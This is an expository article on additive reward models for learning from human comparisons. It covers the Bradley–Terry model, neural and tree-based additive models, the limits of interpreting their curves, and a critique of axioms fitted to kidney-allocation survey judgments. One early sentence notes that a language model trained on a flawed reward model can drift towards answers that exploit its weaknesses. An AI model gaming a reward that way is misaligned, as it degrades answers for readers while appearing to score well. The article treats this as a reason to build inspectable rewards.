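# Generalized additive models as reward models

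## How an additive reward model works

A reward model is a function that gives each option a numerical score, with higher scores for options people tend to prefer. Researchers fit reward models to records of human choices, such as choices between patients waiting for a kidney, routes to work, or two answers to the same question. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the procedure into three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Next they fit a reward model to people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

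That last stage depends heavily on the score. If the reward model has a weakness, the language model can shift towards answers that exploit it and are no better for readers. Developers therefore have a reason to want a score they can inspect, and an additive reward model is one way to get it. The model takes a list of features, meaning measured properties of an option such as its length or accuracy, converts each feature into points with a separate curve, and adds up the points. Anyone who has the curves can redo the addition by hand. It is less clear whether doing so amounts to understanding the model, or how much the restriction to a sum reduces predictive accuracy.

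### Learning scores from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. The record contains the question, both answers and the choice, but no score, so the score has to come from a model of how scores produce choices.

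The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write $r(A)$ for the score of option A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

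Training means finding the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the judge chose option $w$ over option $l$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big),$$

and the training procedure minimises its average over all comparisons. If the model already puts the chosen option three points ahead, the loss is 0.05. If it puts the chosen option three points behind, the loss is 3.05. Comparisons that the model gets confidently wrong therefore do most of the work of changing it.

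The formula assumes that one scale of scores can account for everybody's choices. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. A full table of pairwise probabilities for ten options has 45 free entries, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them. An additive reward model has the same limit, since it changes only how the model computes $r$.

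To build an ordinary reward model for text, developers replace the final output layer of a trained language model with a new layer that produces a single number. The network first converts the question and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the new layer can be as simple as a weighted sum of that list. In that case the last step is already additive, but this doesn't help a reader understand the score because the numbers in the list have no labels.

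### A score made of curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one function per feature and passes the total through a fixed outer function:

$$\text{prediction} = h\Big(\beta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x_j)\Big).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_K$ are the features, $\beta$ is a constant, and the outer function $h$ converts the sum into the kind of prediction needed. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve showing how much each value of feature $j$ adds to or subtracts from the sum. Each curve can take whatever shape fits the data, but it can depend on only one feature.

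Using this sum as the score in the Bradley–Terry model gives the additive reward model. If option A has feature values $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and option B has $b_1, \dots, b_K$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big[f_j(a_j) - f_j(b_j)\big]\Big).$$

Both options use the same curves, and $\beta$ cancels because it appears in both scores. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) derives an expression of this kind from axioms about how people choose.

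Decision theorists have worked with sums of this kind for decades, calling them additive value functions. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes an older method, UTA, in which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos recovered curves made of straight segments from a person's preferences over pairs of objects. Preferences of the form "A over B" don't determine the vertical position or overall scale of the curves. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale, because doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities.

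A feature that has the same value for both options contributes $f_j(a_j) - f_j(b_j) = 0$, whatever the shape of its curve. When a judge compares two answers to the same question, every property of the question therefore cancels. So a purely additive model cannot represent a judge who prefers short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones, unless the designer adds a pairwise interaction term, which is a function of two features.

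### Two answers, worked through

Take a model with two features, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and length in words, and suppose training has produced curves with these values:

| | Accuracy | Points | Length | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 2.0 | 600 words | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 200 words | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| A minus B | | +0.8 | | −0.7 | +0.1 |

The predicted probability that a judge prefers A is $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.525$, which is close to even. The scores of 1.7 and 1.6 are similar even though the answers differ, because A is well ahead on accuracy but loses almost all of that lead on length. The model would give A a 69% chance if the answers differed only in accuracy and a 33% chance if they differed only in length. A developer who thinks that 400 extra words should not cancel a real gain in accuracy can see that the length curve is the one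 to question.

The height of a curve, on the other hand, means nothing by itself. Add 5 to the length curve everywhere. The length contributions become 4.7 and 5.4, the scores become 6.7 and 6.6, and the difference is still 0.1. In general

$$\big[f_j(a_j) + c\big] - \big[f_j(b_j) + c\big] = f_j(a_j) - f_j(b_j),$$

so no quantity of comparisons can reveal the constant $c$. Ordinary GAMs have a milder version of the same problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that one can add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. With comparisons, no compensating subtraction is necessary.

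The usual remedy is to shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A's −0.3 then means that 600 words contributes 0.3 points less than the average length contribution in the training set. Centering the same curve on a different set of training answers could change −0.3 to +0.2 without changing any prediction, but the −0.7 difference between A and B would stay the same.

### Training a neural additive model

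In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues proposed using a small neural network for each shape function. They used these models to predict outcomes such as house prices, credit scores and deaths in intensive care. The same architecture can be trained as a reward model by replacing the original loss with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Each feature gets its own subnetwork, which takes in one number and outputs one number. The standard version has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, for a total of 6,401 parameters per feature. The subnetworks are not connected before the final addition, so the output of the length subnetwork, for example, cannot depend on accuracy.

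In a training step on the two answers, the program runs the accuracy subnetwork on 0.9 and 0.7, and the length subnetwork on 600 and 200. It adds up each answer's contributions, subtracts B's total from A's, and gets a probability of 0.525 for A. If the judge chose B, the loss is 0.74. The program then uses backpropagation (the standard method for working out how each parameter affected the loss) to correct all the subnetworks at once. The accuracy curve moves down at 0.9 and up at 0.7, and the length curve moves down at 600 and up at 200. Both curves receive a correction of the same size, because a single comparison doesn't show whether accuracy or length decided the judge's choice. Separating their effects takes many pairs in which the features differ in other combinations.

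The subnetworks have to train together, as Kishimoto et al. (2026) also describe in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) instead trained one network per feature separately on California house prices and combined their outputs in a weighted sum. The mean squared error was 0.499, barely better than linear regression, against about 0.39 for networks trained jointly. A network trained alone also picks up the effects of anything correlated with its feature. If accurate answers also tend to be long, a length curve fitted alone will include some of the effect of accuracy, and the sum will count accuracy twice. Joint training removes the double counting, although when features are closely related, several different sets of curves may still fit equally well, a condition called concurvity.

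Networks this flexible can also fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues minimise

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda_1 \times \text{output penalty} + \lambda_2 \times \text{weight decay},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are settings that the designer tunes. The output penalty is the average squared output of the subnetworks, and it keeps a curve near zero unless the data push it away. In a model of comparisons it does a second job: since constants cancel in the loss, the penalty is free to pull each curve to the height at which its average is about zero. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Two further methods switch off parts of the model at random during training. Dropout does this to hidden units inside a subnetwork, which smooths its curve, and feature dropout does it to whole subnetworks, which encourages the model to spread credit across correlated features instead of loading it all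 onto one of them.

Finally, one trains the model many times. For their accuracy tests, Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 models, each trained on a different random split of the data. The average of several sums of curves is still a sum of curves, so it is just as readable. In their plots, they drew each model's curve as a thin line, with up to a hundred lines over shading that shows how much data there was. The lines lie close together where the models learned similar shapes and tend to spread apart where data are scarce.

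### Straight lines, splines and boosted trees

The simplest alternative to using a neural network for each curve is a straight line, $f_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$, which turns the additive reward model into logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. A reader then has only one number per feature to look at. But a straight line through the two length values in the example, 0.4 at 200 words and −0.3 at 600, rises to 0.75 at zero words, so the model would give its highest length score to an empty answer.

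Hastie and Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s using splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. They fitted the curves by backfitting, which cycles through the features and refits each curve to the error left by the others. Smoothness is a drawback when the true relationship has a jump, for example because a judge stops reading at a page break.

Boosted trees handle jumps well, and the explainable boosting machine is a GAM built from them. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents the software package that first implemented it, and *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The program sorts each feature's values into bins holding roughly equal amounts of data and starts every curve at zero. It then grows a shallow decision tree using only the first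 feature, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate such as 0.01, and adds them to that feature's curve. The next tree uses only the second feature and fits the remaining error. After the last feature, the program returns to the first, and it repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Each finished curve is a lookup table with one entry per bin.

When the model is trained on comparisons, the remaining error is the difference between the judge's choice and the predicted probability. In the example where the judge chose B, answer A's bins would receive −0.525 and answer B's bins +0.525, before averaging and multiplying by the learning rate.

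Agarwal and colleagues wanted neural networks to fit jumps as well as trees do, so they designed a hidden unit, the ExU, whose output can change steeply over a tiny change in input. According to the review by Zhang, Martinelli and John, later work found that ordinary units do better in practice. Others doubt that one-dimensional curves need deep networks. In *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024), Zhang, Barr and Paisley fix most of the network in advance and train only about a hundred weights per feature. Their model has 1,201 parameters on the California housing data, compared with 83,000 for a neural additive model. Their training problem also has no local optima to get stuck in, so the result does not depend on the random starting point.

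Agarwal and colleagues compared several of these model types on two prediction tasks. The figures are root mean squared errors, and lower is better:

| Model | California house prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees, unrestricted | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep neural network, unrestricted | 0.492 | 3.324 |

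Replacing linear regression's straight lines with curves closes most of its gap to the deep network. Neural and tree-based curves perform about equally well. The remaining gap is 5% on credit scores and 14% on housing, where latitude and longitude matter jointly but an additive model has to treat them separately. Neither task involves human preferences, so the table is useful for comparing curves but is only weak evidence about reward models.

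All of these methods estimate each curve, but a smooth plot can hide how uncertain the estimate is. Error bands for explainable boosting machines usually come from retraining on resampled data, which is slow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes the procedure to average the trees instead of adding them up, and derives confidence intervals for each curve. The computation needed for these intervals depends on the number of bins, not the size of the dataset.

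### What the architecture guarantees

Whatever makes the curves, three properties hold for every additive reward model, however badly trained.

The contributions sum exactly to the score. A's 2.0 and −0.3 are the numbers the program added to get 1.7, so explaining the score doesn't require a second model. Many explanation methods for neural networks do fit a second, simpler model around one prediction, and that model may be wrong about the original. The contributions add up as scores, not as probabilities. A gain of 0.7 points raises a 52.5% chance to 69%, but a 95% chance only to about 97.5%.

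Changing one feature changes only that feature's term. Cut answer A to 200 words at the same accuracy and its score rises by 0.7, to 2.4, exactly as it would for any other answer going from 600 words to 200. Di Cecco gives a test for this property that works on any model. Take two options, swap one feature between them, and compare the four scores:

$$r(0.9, 600) - r(0.9, 200) - r(0.7, 600) + r(0.7, 200) = 1.7 - 2.4 - 0.9 + 1.6 = 0.$$

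He proves that the result is zero for every pair of options and every feature if and only if the model is additive. If the model had scored the short, accurate answer 3.0 instead of 2.4, the result would have been −0.6, which would show that accuracy and length interact.

This independence also makes the model easy to edit. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending, found that its curve for race assigned Black defendants a higher risk, and noted that one can set that curve to zero without changing the others. They advise training with such a feature and removing its curve afterwards. If the feature is left out of training, the curves of correlated features can absorb its effect, which makes the effect much harder to find. A developer who objects to the length curve could likewise set it to zero after training, which would raise A's chance against B from 52.5% to 69%.

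An additive function can be shown in full with one plot per feature. One of the credit-score examples lists 24 features. Tabulating an additive function of those features at ten values each takes 240 entries, compared with $10^{24}$ for an unrestricted function.

### What it does not guarantee

The curves don't necessarily show how the judge decides. Training finds the sum of curves that best predicts the judge's choices, even if the judge never added anything up. Suppose long answers in the data were also repetitive, and the repetition was what annoyed people. A model with no feature for repetition would then give answers lower scores for their length. Agarwal and colleagues say that their plots show exactly how a model predicts, but not why it learned to predict that way. In their intensive-care model, patients with AIDS have a lower predicted risk of dying. Doctors thought this was probably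 correct, since AIDS is among the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care, but it would be a bad mistake to read the curve as evidence that AIDS protects people.

A feature may also not measure what its name suggests. The same model has a curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, and the risk drops suddenly at the value 332. The drop comes from the way missing values were filled in. Most patients had never had the measurement, and whoever prepared the data had given them the average, which was 332, so the curve at that value reflects the risk of patients whose doctors saw no need for the test. The "accuracy" of 0.9 in the two-answer example may have the same problem. If an automatic checker produced it, the curve shows how people respond to whatever the checker measures, including its mistakes.

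People can also miss faults that are visible in the curves. If people's choices depend on combinations of features, the best-fitting sum may have very jagged curves to make up for the missing combinations. Di Cecco argues that such curves are unreadable even though each is one-dimensional. He cites an extreme case, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which shows that any continuous function of many variables can be built from addition and functions of a single variable. Those single-variable functions are generally far too irregular to interpret. Milder irregularities can also be hard to explain. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed the intensive-care curves with a doctor and still could not explain a dip in risk at one level of bilirubin, a product of the breakdown of red blood cells.

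## Kidney allocation: additivity derived from axioms and fitted to individual judgments

Researchers have asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a donated kidney. Cousins and colleagues used the answers to fit a separate reward model to each person, with each model a sum of curves. Most designers choose this form because it is easy to inspect, but Cousins and colleagues also derive it from simple rules that a person's choices might follow.

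They based their account of how people choose partly on interviews. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the US to decide between patients and explain their reasons. Ten used a threshold or reshaped a feature in some other way. One participant thought a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether there were one child or two, so they considered only whether a patient had any dependents. A curve that jumps between zero and one and then stays flat describes that rule exactly. Other participants counted points for each patient, which is close to adding up contributions from each feature.

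Some of the explanations don't fit a sum of curves. Two participants said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the value of one feature depended on another. One participant ignored waiting time because the two patients' waits differed by only two years. Another gave it extra weight because the patients were otherwise so similar. In the last two cases, the weight of waiting time depended on the other patient, which a model that scores each patient separately can't represent.

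### The five axioms

Write $H(A,B)$ for the probability that a person chooses patient A over patient B. Cousins and colleagues propose five axioms:

1. *Complementarity.* $H(A,B) = 1 - H(B,A)$. Swapping the patients' positions on the screen makes no difference.
2. *Weak transitivity.* $H(A,C) = f\big(H(A,B),\,H(B,C)\big)$ for some continuous function $f$, which is the same for all patients.
3. *Codomain span.* For any patient A and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a patient B with $H(A,B) = p$.
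4. *Noninteractive compositionality.* Suppose B differs from A in one feature, C differs from A in another, and D has both changes. Then $H(A,D)$ "can be computed from" $H(A,B)$ and $H(A,C)$.
5. *Conditionally interactive compositionality.* The same as axiom 4, but only when both changed features lie outside a chosen set $\omega$ of context features.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a simple example of weak transitivity, in which $f$ multiplies the odds. If someone who follows the model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Her odds of choosing A over C are then $(7/3) \times (7/3)$, or about 5.4 to 1, which means she chooses A 84% of the time.

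Cousins and colleagues think many people would find the first three axioms desirable. They don't expect the last two to hold for everyone, or even for one person all the time.

### From choices to a score

Together, axioms 1 to 3 make $f$ behave like addition. Complementarity gives $H(A,A) = \tfrac12$, so comparing a patient with itself adds nothing to a chain of comparisons: $f(u, \tfrac12) = u$. Going from A to B and back again returns to one half, so $f(u, 1-u) = \tfrac12$. A chain of four patients must also give the same answer however one groups it:

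$$f\big(f(u,v),\,w\big) = f\big(u,\,f(v,w)\big).$$

Here $\tfrac12$ corresponds to 0 in ordinary addition, and $1-u$ corresponds to $-u$. Codomain span ensures that suitable patients exist for every $u$, $v$ and $w$, so the equations hold for all probabilities between 0 and 1.

A theorem of Aczél's, which *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) restates, covers exactly this situation. A continuous operation on an interval with these properties is addition on a stretched scale. That is, there is a continuous increasing function $\sigma$ with

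$$f(u,v) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{-1}(u) + \sigma^{-1}(v)\big).$$

The score follows in one more step. Pick any patient R as a reference and define $h(x) = \sigma^{-1}(H(x,R))$. Then compare A with B by way of R:

$$H(A,B) = f\big(H(A,R),\,H(R,B)\big) = \sigma\big(h(A) - h(B)\big).$$

The minus sign comes from complementarity, since $H(R,B) = 1 - H(B,R)$ and $\sigma^{-1}(1-p) = -\sigma^{-1}(p)$.

The appendix of Cousins and colleagues reaches the same result by a longer argument, but one step doesn't work as written. They first show that $f$ is symmetric. Then they cite a theorem about Deep Sets, a type of neural network for unordered collections, to write $f(u,v) = \rho(\phi(u) + \phi(v))$, where $\phi$ turns each probability into a single number. But *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that some continuous symmetric functions of $M$ inputs need at least $M$ numbers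 per input in such a sum, so with two inputs, one number each may not be enough. Aczél's theorem repairs the argument. It also makes the first step unnecessary because it doesn't require assuming symmetry for two arguments, as *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* (2011) points out.

The axioms also rule out certainty. Suppose a person were certain to choose A over C and B over C. Then $H(A,B) = f(1,0)$. But computing $H(A,A)$ by way of C also gives $f(1,0)$, and $H(A,A)$ is one half. So she would have to be indifferent between A and B, however different they were. Cousins and colleagues note this conflict and conclude that every probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

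So far, $\sigma$ need not be the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. It could equally be the cumulative normal distribution. To get the logistic function, Cousins and colleagues add an axiom of Luce's about choices among three or more options, which says that making another option available must not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B. The ratio for A over C is then the ratio for A over B times the ratio for B over C, so the logarithms of these ratios add. These logarithms are log-odds, which the logistic function converts into probabilities.

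### How weak is weak transitivity?

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as strictly weaker than the classical ones. They write that weak transitivity does not assume that preferences are globally transitive or come from a single latent utility function, which is true of weak transitivity taken alone. For example, a person who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, satisfies both complementarity and weak transitivity, with a function for which $f(0.9, 0.9) = 0.1$.

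With codomain span added, however, the derivation above gives every patient a latent score $h$. Preferences are then transitive in a strong sense. If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, she must choose A over C more than 70% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) classes models of this form as Fechner models, in which choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. It also describes weaker models, which divide that difference by another function that depends on the pair. In the weaker models, choices between two patients who are hard to compare can be nearly even when one has a much higher score, which the first three axioms rule out.

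So the theorem depends heavily on codomain span, which Cousins and colleagues call a technical condition. This condition fails in their own data. One of their two surveys described patients by four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 possible patients. When any one patient is compared with all the possible patients, a person's choice probabilities can take at most 81 different values, so they cannot cover every probability between 0 and 1. The theorem applies only if one imagines the features extended to a continuous and unlimited range.

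Their theorem has a separate part for countable sets of options, which needs only complementarity. Under this part, $H(A,B)$ is some function of $h(A) - h(B)$, but the construction gives each option a different power of two as its score. For instance, the three options in the cycle could have the scores 2, 4 and 8. Every pair then has a different gap, so the outer function can assign the right probability to each gap and need not be increasing. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show which option the person prefers.

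### From a score to a sum of curves

Axiom 4 has to split the score into one curve per feature. If its phrase "can be computed from" is read literally, the phrase allows any fixed formula, and the axiom is too weak to do this.

Here is a person who shows why. She gives each of two features a positive weight, adds the weights, and chooses between patients with odds equal to the ratio of their totals. Take these four patients:

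| Patient | Weights | Total | Odds against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 + 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 + 3 | 6 | 3 |

D's odds equal B's plus C's minus one, whatever the weights are. If the weights can be any positive numbers, she satisfies axioms 1 to 4 as written. But her score is the logarithm of the total, which is not a sum of curves. Raising the first weight from 1 to 3 adds 0.69 to the score when the second weight is 1, but only 0.41 when it is 3.

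The appendix proof fails for her formula at a step that appeals to symmetry. The proof writes the gap between A's and D's scores as the average of two totals. The first adds the two changes as measured from A ($0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39$), and the second adds the same changes as measured on the way into D ($0.41 + 0.41 = 0.81$). Their average, 1.10, is the correct gap. The proof then concludes that the two totals must be equal because the axiom also applies when one starts from D and works back to A. The axiom does hold for her formula in both directions, but the totals still differ.

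The theorem holds if "computed from" means computed with the same $f$ as in axiom 2. Then $H(A,D) = f(H(A,B), H(A,C))$, and applying $\sigma^{-1}$ to both sides gives

$$h(A) - h(D) = \big[h(A) - h(B)\big] + \big[h(A) - h(C)\big].$$

Rearranged, this is $h(D) - h(B) - h(C) + h(A) = 0$, Di Cecco's four-score test for interactions. With no interactions, one can start from the reference patient R, change the features to those of patient $x$ one at a time, and add up the effects:

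$$h(x) = h(R) + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j),$$

where $f_j(x_j)$ is the effect on R's score of changing only feature $j$. Those are the shape functions. With this reading the derivation is sound, but axiom 4 now comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who doubts that people add up features has no more reason to accept the axiom than to accept the sum.

### An older derivation, from rankings

Additive conjoint measurement, which Debreu introduced in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964, derives an additive score without using probabilities. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* describes the theory as based on qualitative comparisons between options with several attributes, so it requires knowing only which patient a person prefers.

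The older theory's central condition is independence: if more life-years are better among patients with no dependents, they must also be better among patients with two. For two features, independence isn't enough, so the theory adds a cancellation rule. The version for ties, called the Thomsen condition, requires that if $(a,y)$ ties with $(b,x)$ and $(b,z)$ ties with $(c,y)$, then $(a,z)$ ties with $(c,x)$. Any sum has this property, because adding the two equations and cancelling the terms for $b$ and $y$ gives the third. The theory also needs solvability, which means roughly that some change in one feature can exactly offset a change in another. Gonzales observes that the standard theorems require solvability for every feature, which rules out discrete ones. The number of dependents is discrete, so the older theory is hard to apply to the kidney surveys for much the same reason that codomain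 span is.

The person who adds weights counts as additive in conjoint measurement but not in a reward model. She ranks patients by a sum, and conjoint measurement considers only the order, so the score can be transformed in any way that preserves it. In a reward model, the choice probabilities fix the scale, and her features interact on that scale. A developer who needs only the better of two options could accept an additive model of her ranking, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices would still show an interaction.

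### When life-years matter only without dependents

Other interactions survive any stretching of the scale. Suppose a judge cares about the years a patient would gain, but only if the patient has no dependents. If there are dependents, she thinks the patient should live for their sake and stops counting years. The table gives her utilities, along with the additive model that fits them best by least squares when all four kinds of patient are equally common:

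| Patient | Judge's utility | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| No gain, no dependents | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gain, no dependents | 1 | 0.75 |
| No gain, dependents | 2 | 1.75 |
| Gain, dependents | 2 | 2.25 |

The life-years curve rises by 0.5 for everyone, but the true effect is 1 for patients without dependents and 0 for patients with them. If these utilities are Bradley–Terry scores, the judge picks the patient with more life-years to gain 73% of the time when neither patient has dependents and 50% of the time when both do. The additive model predicts 62% in both cases.

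The curve also depends on which patients are in the sample. If 90% of them had dependents, the least-squares effect would be 0.1 instead of 0.5, even though the judge's preferences would be the same.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect this fault. The additive model ranks the four patients correctly except that it breaks the tie between the last two. The judge chooses between those two at random, so any prediction is right half the time, and the model's accuracy on these patients equals that of the true utilities. The model can rank patients wrongly once a third feature is involved. For example, suppose heavy drinking lowers a patient's utility by 0.7, and neither of two patients has dependents. One is a drinker who would gain years, and the other is a non-drinker who would not. The drinker's true utility is 0.3 higher, but the additive model scores the non-drinker 0.2 higher. The judge chooses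 the drinker only 57% of the time, so even this mistake lowers accuracy on that pair only to 43%, from 57%.

Cousins and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from axiom 5, the conditional GAM tree, which sorts patients by their context features and then applies a different set of curves to each group. With dependents as the context, this judge's model would have a life-years curve that rises from 0 to 1 for patients without dependents and a flat one for patients with dependents. Having dependents would still add 2 points through a separate curve. The model reproduces all four utilities.

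A tree with one context feature is equivalent to an additive score plus a pairwise interaction term between that feature and each of the others. This adds moderate complexity. In the survey with four three-valued features, an additive score has 8 free numbers, a tree with one context feature has 20, and an unrestricted score has 80. A reader has three versions of each remaining curve to compare. The tree cannot represent an interaction between two features that are both outside the context, such as drinking and past crimes when the context is dependents.

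### Fifty-five people and five simulated judges

The judgments came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people to compare 60 pairs of patients a day for up to ten days. Study One described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, and serious past crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly work hours after the transplant, and obesity. Cousins and colleagues kept 15 people from Study One, with about 383 answers each, and 40 from Study Two, with about 330 each. They also wrote rules for five simulated judges and generated 1,000 comparisons from each.

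They fitted a separate model for each person, training on a random 70% of the person's answers and testing on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. Their two-stage model (a curve for each feature, then a comparison of the totals) used one context feature for the real participants and none for the simulated judges. To choose the context feature, they set aside a fifth of the training data and kept the feature that best predicted those answers. A small penalty discouraged a feature's curves from differing much between groups. They required every curve to be monotone (only rising or only falling).

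The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets. Chance is about 0.50.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | .90 (.06) | .90 (.05) | .89 (.10) |
| Logistic regression | .90 (.06) | .89 (.05) | .85 (.07) |
| GAM with splines | .87 (.09) | .84 (.11) | .88 (.08) |
| Neural network | .89 (.05) | .86 (.06) | .87 (.08) |
| Random forest | .86 (.05) | .85 (.04) | .87 (.08) |
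| Neural score with Bradley–Terry rule | .90 (.06) | .78 (.06) | .77 (.06) |

The two-stage figures come from training with cross-entropy, which is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. Training with hinge loss, which penalizes the model only when the chosen patient's score doesn't lead by a set margin, worked almost exactly as well.

On real judgments, the two-stage model and logistic regression are about equally accurate. If the bracketed figures describe the spread between people, the standard error of each average is about 0.015 in Study One and 0.008 in Study Two, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that either model is better. Cousins and colleagues also compared the two models on each participant and call their accuracy comparable in every case. The two-stage model's lead on simulated judges is larger, at 0.04, but it is an average over only five judges. The researchers chose those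 judges' rules because people in interviews had described similar ones.

The unrestricted models did no better, which suggests that restricting the score to curves and one context feature loses little accuracy here, though they had only 231 examples to learn from (70% of 330 answers). In further tests with 10 to 100 training comparisons, the two-stage model reached high accuracy with fewer comparisons than the others, most clearly on the simulated judges. The model in the last row of the table, a small neural network that scores each patient, is the closest to an ordinary reward model. It can represent any additive score, so its 0.77 on the simulated judges must be due to how it learned, and a better-tuned network might close the gap.

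### Why the spline GAM did worse

Oddly, the model closest in form to the two-stage model trails it by 0.03 and 0.06 on data from real people. Additivity can't be the main reason, because logistic regression is a stricter additive model and scores 0.90 and 0.89.

A more likely cause is that the GAM is too flexible for small samples. A spline can bend to fit the data, and when a feature has only three possible values, the data do little to constrain the curve between them. The GAM seems to have fit some people very badly, since its standard deviation in Study Two is 0.11, about twice that of logistic regression. On the simulated judges, the GAM had 700 training comparisons instead of 231, and it came within 0.01 of the two-stage model.

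The form of the input may also matter. Cousins and colleagues gave logistic regression the differences between the two patients' features, which forces it to treat both patients alike. If the spline GAM received each patient's features separately, it had to learn two curves for life-years from the same answers, one for the patient on the left and one for the patient on the right, and any difference between the curves would be noise. Input form may have affected the random forests in a similar way. Boerstler and colleagues gave theirs both the differences and the raw features and report accuracies of 91% and 89%, compared with 86% and 85% in the table. However, they may also have included the repeated pairs that Cousins and colleagues removed.

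The published comparison doesn't vary additivity, monotone curves and the context feature one at a time, so it can't separate their effects. The tests on simulated judges come closest, because the two-stage model had no context feature there. In those tests, replacing logistic regression's straight lines with monotone curves raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.89, and monotone curves and free splines differed by 0.01. On real people, monotone curves and a context feature together added at most 0.01 to logistic regression's accuracy. Fitting a monotone additive model without a context feature to the same 55 people would show whether any of that gain came from the context feature.

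Restricting curves to be monotone is sensible for life-years, since few people would favour a patient for having less to gain, but it is questionable for obesity. Boerstler and colleagues used a scale that runs from underweight through normal weight to very morbidly obese. Someone who prefers patients of normal weight to those at either end has a curve that rises and then falls, and a monotone model would flatten part of it. A reader might then conclude that this person doesn't count being underweight against a patient.

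### Participant P4 and the simulated judges

Cousins and colleagues use the curves to describe how one Study One participant, P4, makes choices. Dependents and alcohol contribute most to P4's choices, and past crimes hardly matter. Going from no dependents to one raises a patient's score much more than going from one to two. Decades of life gained matter only if the patient has no dependents, as for the judge in the life-years example. For some numbers of dependents, the effects of life gained and alcohol also have thresholds.

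Logistic regression, which fits one slope per feature, captured only the large effects of dependents and alcohol and the irrelevance of crimes. A decision tree captured the interaction and the jump at one dependent, but not the irrelevance of crimes. The two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of P4's test answers, logistic regression 76% and the tree 70%.

The description of P4 is plausible, but the accuracies don't confirm it. The standard deviation of accuracy across repetitions was 5 points for the two-stage model and 4 for logistic regression, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. The choice of context feature is also uncertain. For a typical Study One participant, a fifth of the training data is about 54 comparisons. At P4's level of accuracy, the standard error on a sample that size is between 5 and 6 points, which is enough for the wrong feature to score highest. New comparisons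 that varied only life gained, some between patients with dependents and some between patients without, would test the interaction directly.

Simulated judges follow a known rule, so one can check the fitted curves against it. Judge DM1 gives a point to whichever patient would gain more years, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. Random noise from a standard normal distribution then shifts the difference in points, and DM1 chooses the patient who is ahead. The fitted curve for dependents jumps after zero and the curve for waiting time jumps after six years, which matches the rule. Logistic regression fits both as steady slopes. The two-stage model's accuracy on DM1 is only 76%, against 74% for logistic regression, but the noise limits every model's accuracy because DM1 chooses a patient with a one-point lead only 84% of the time.

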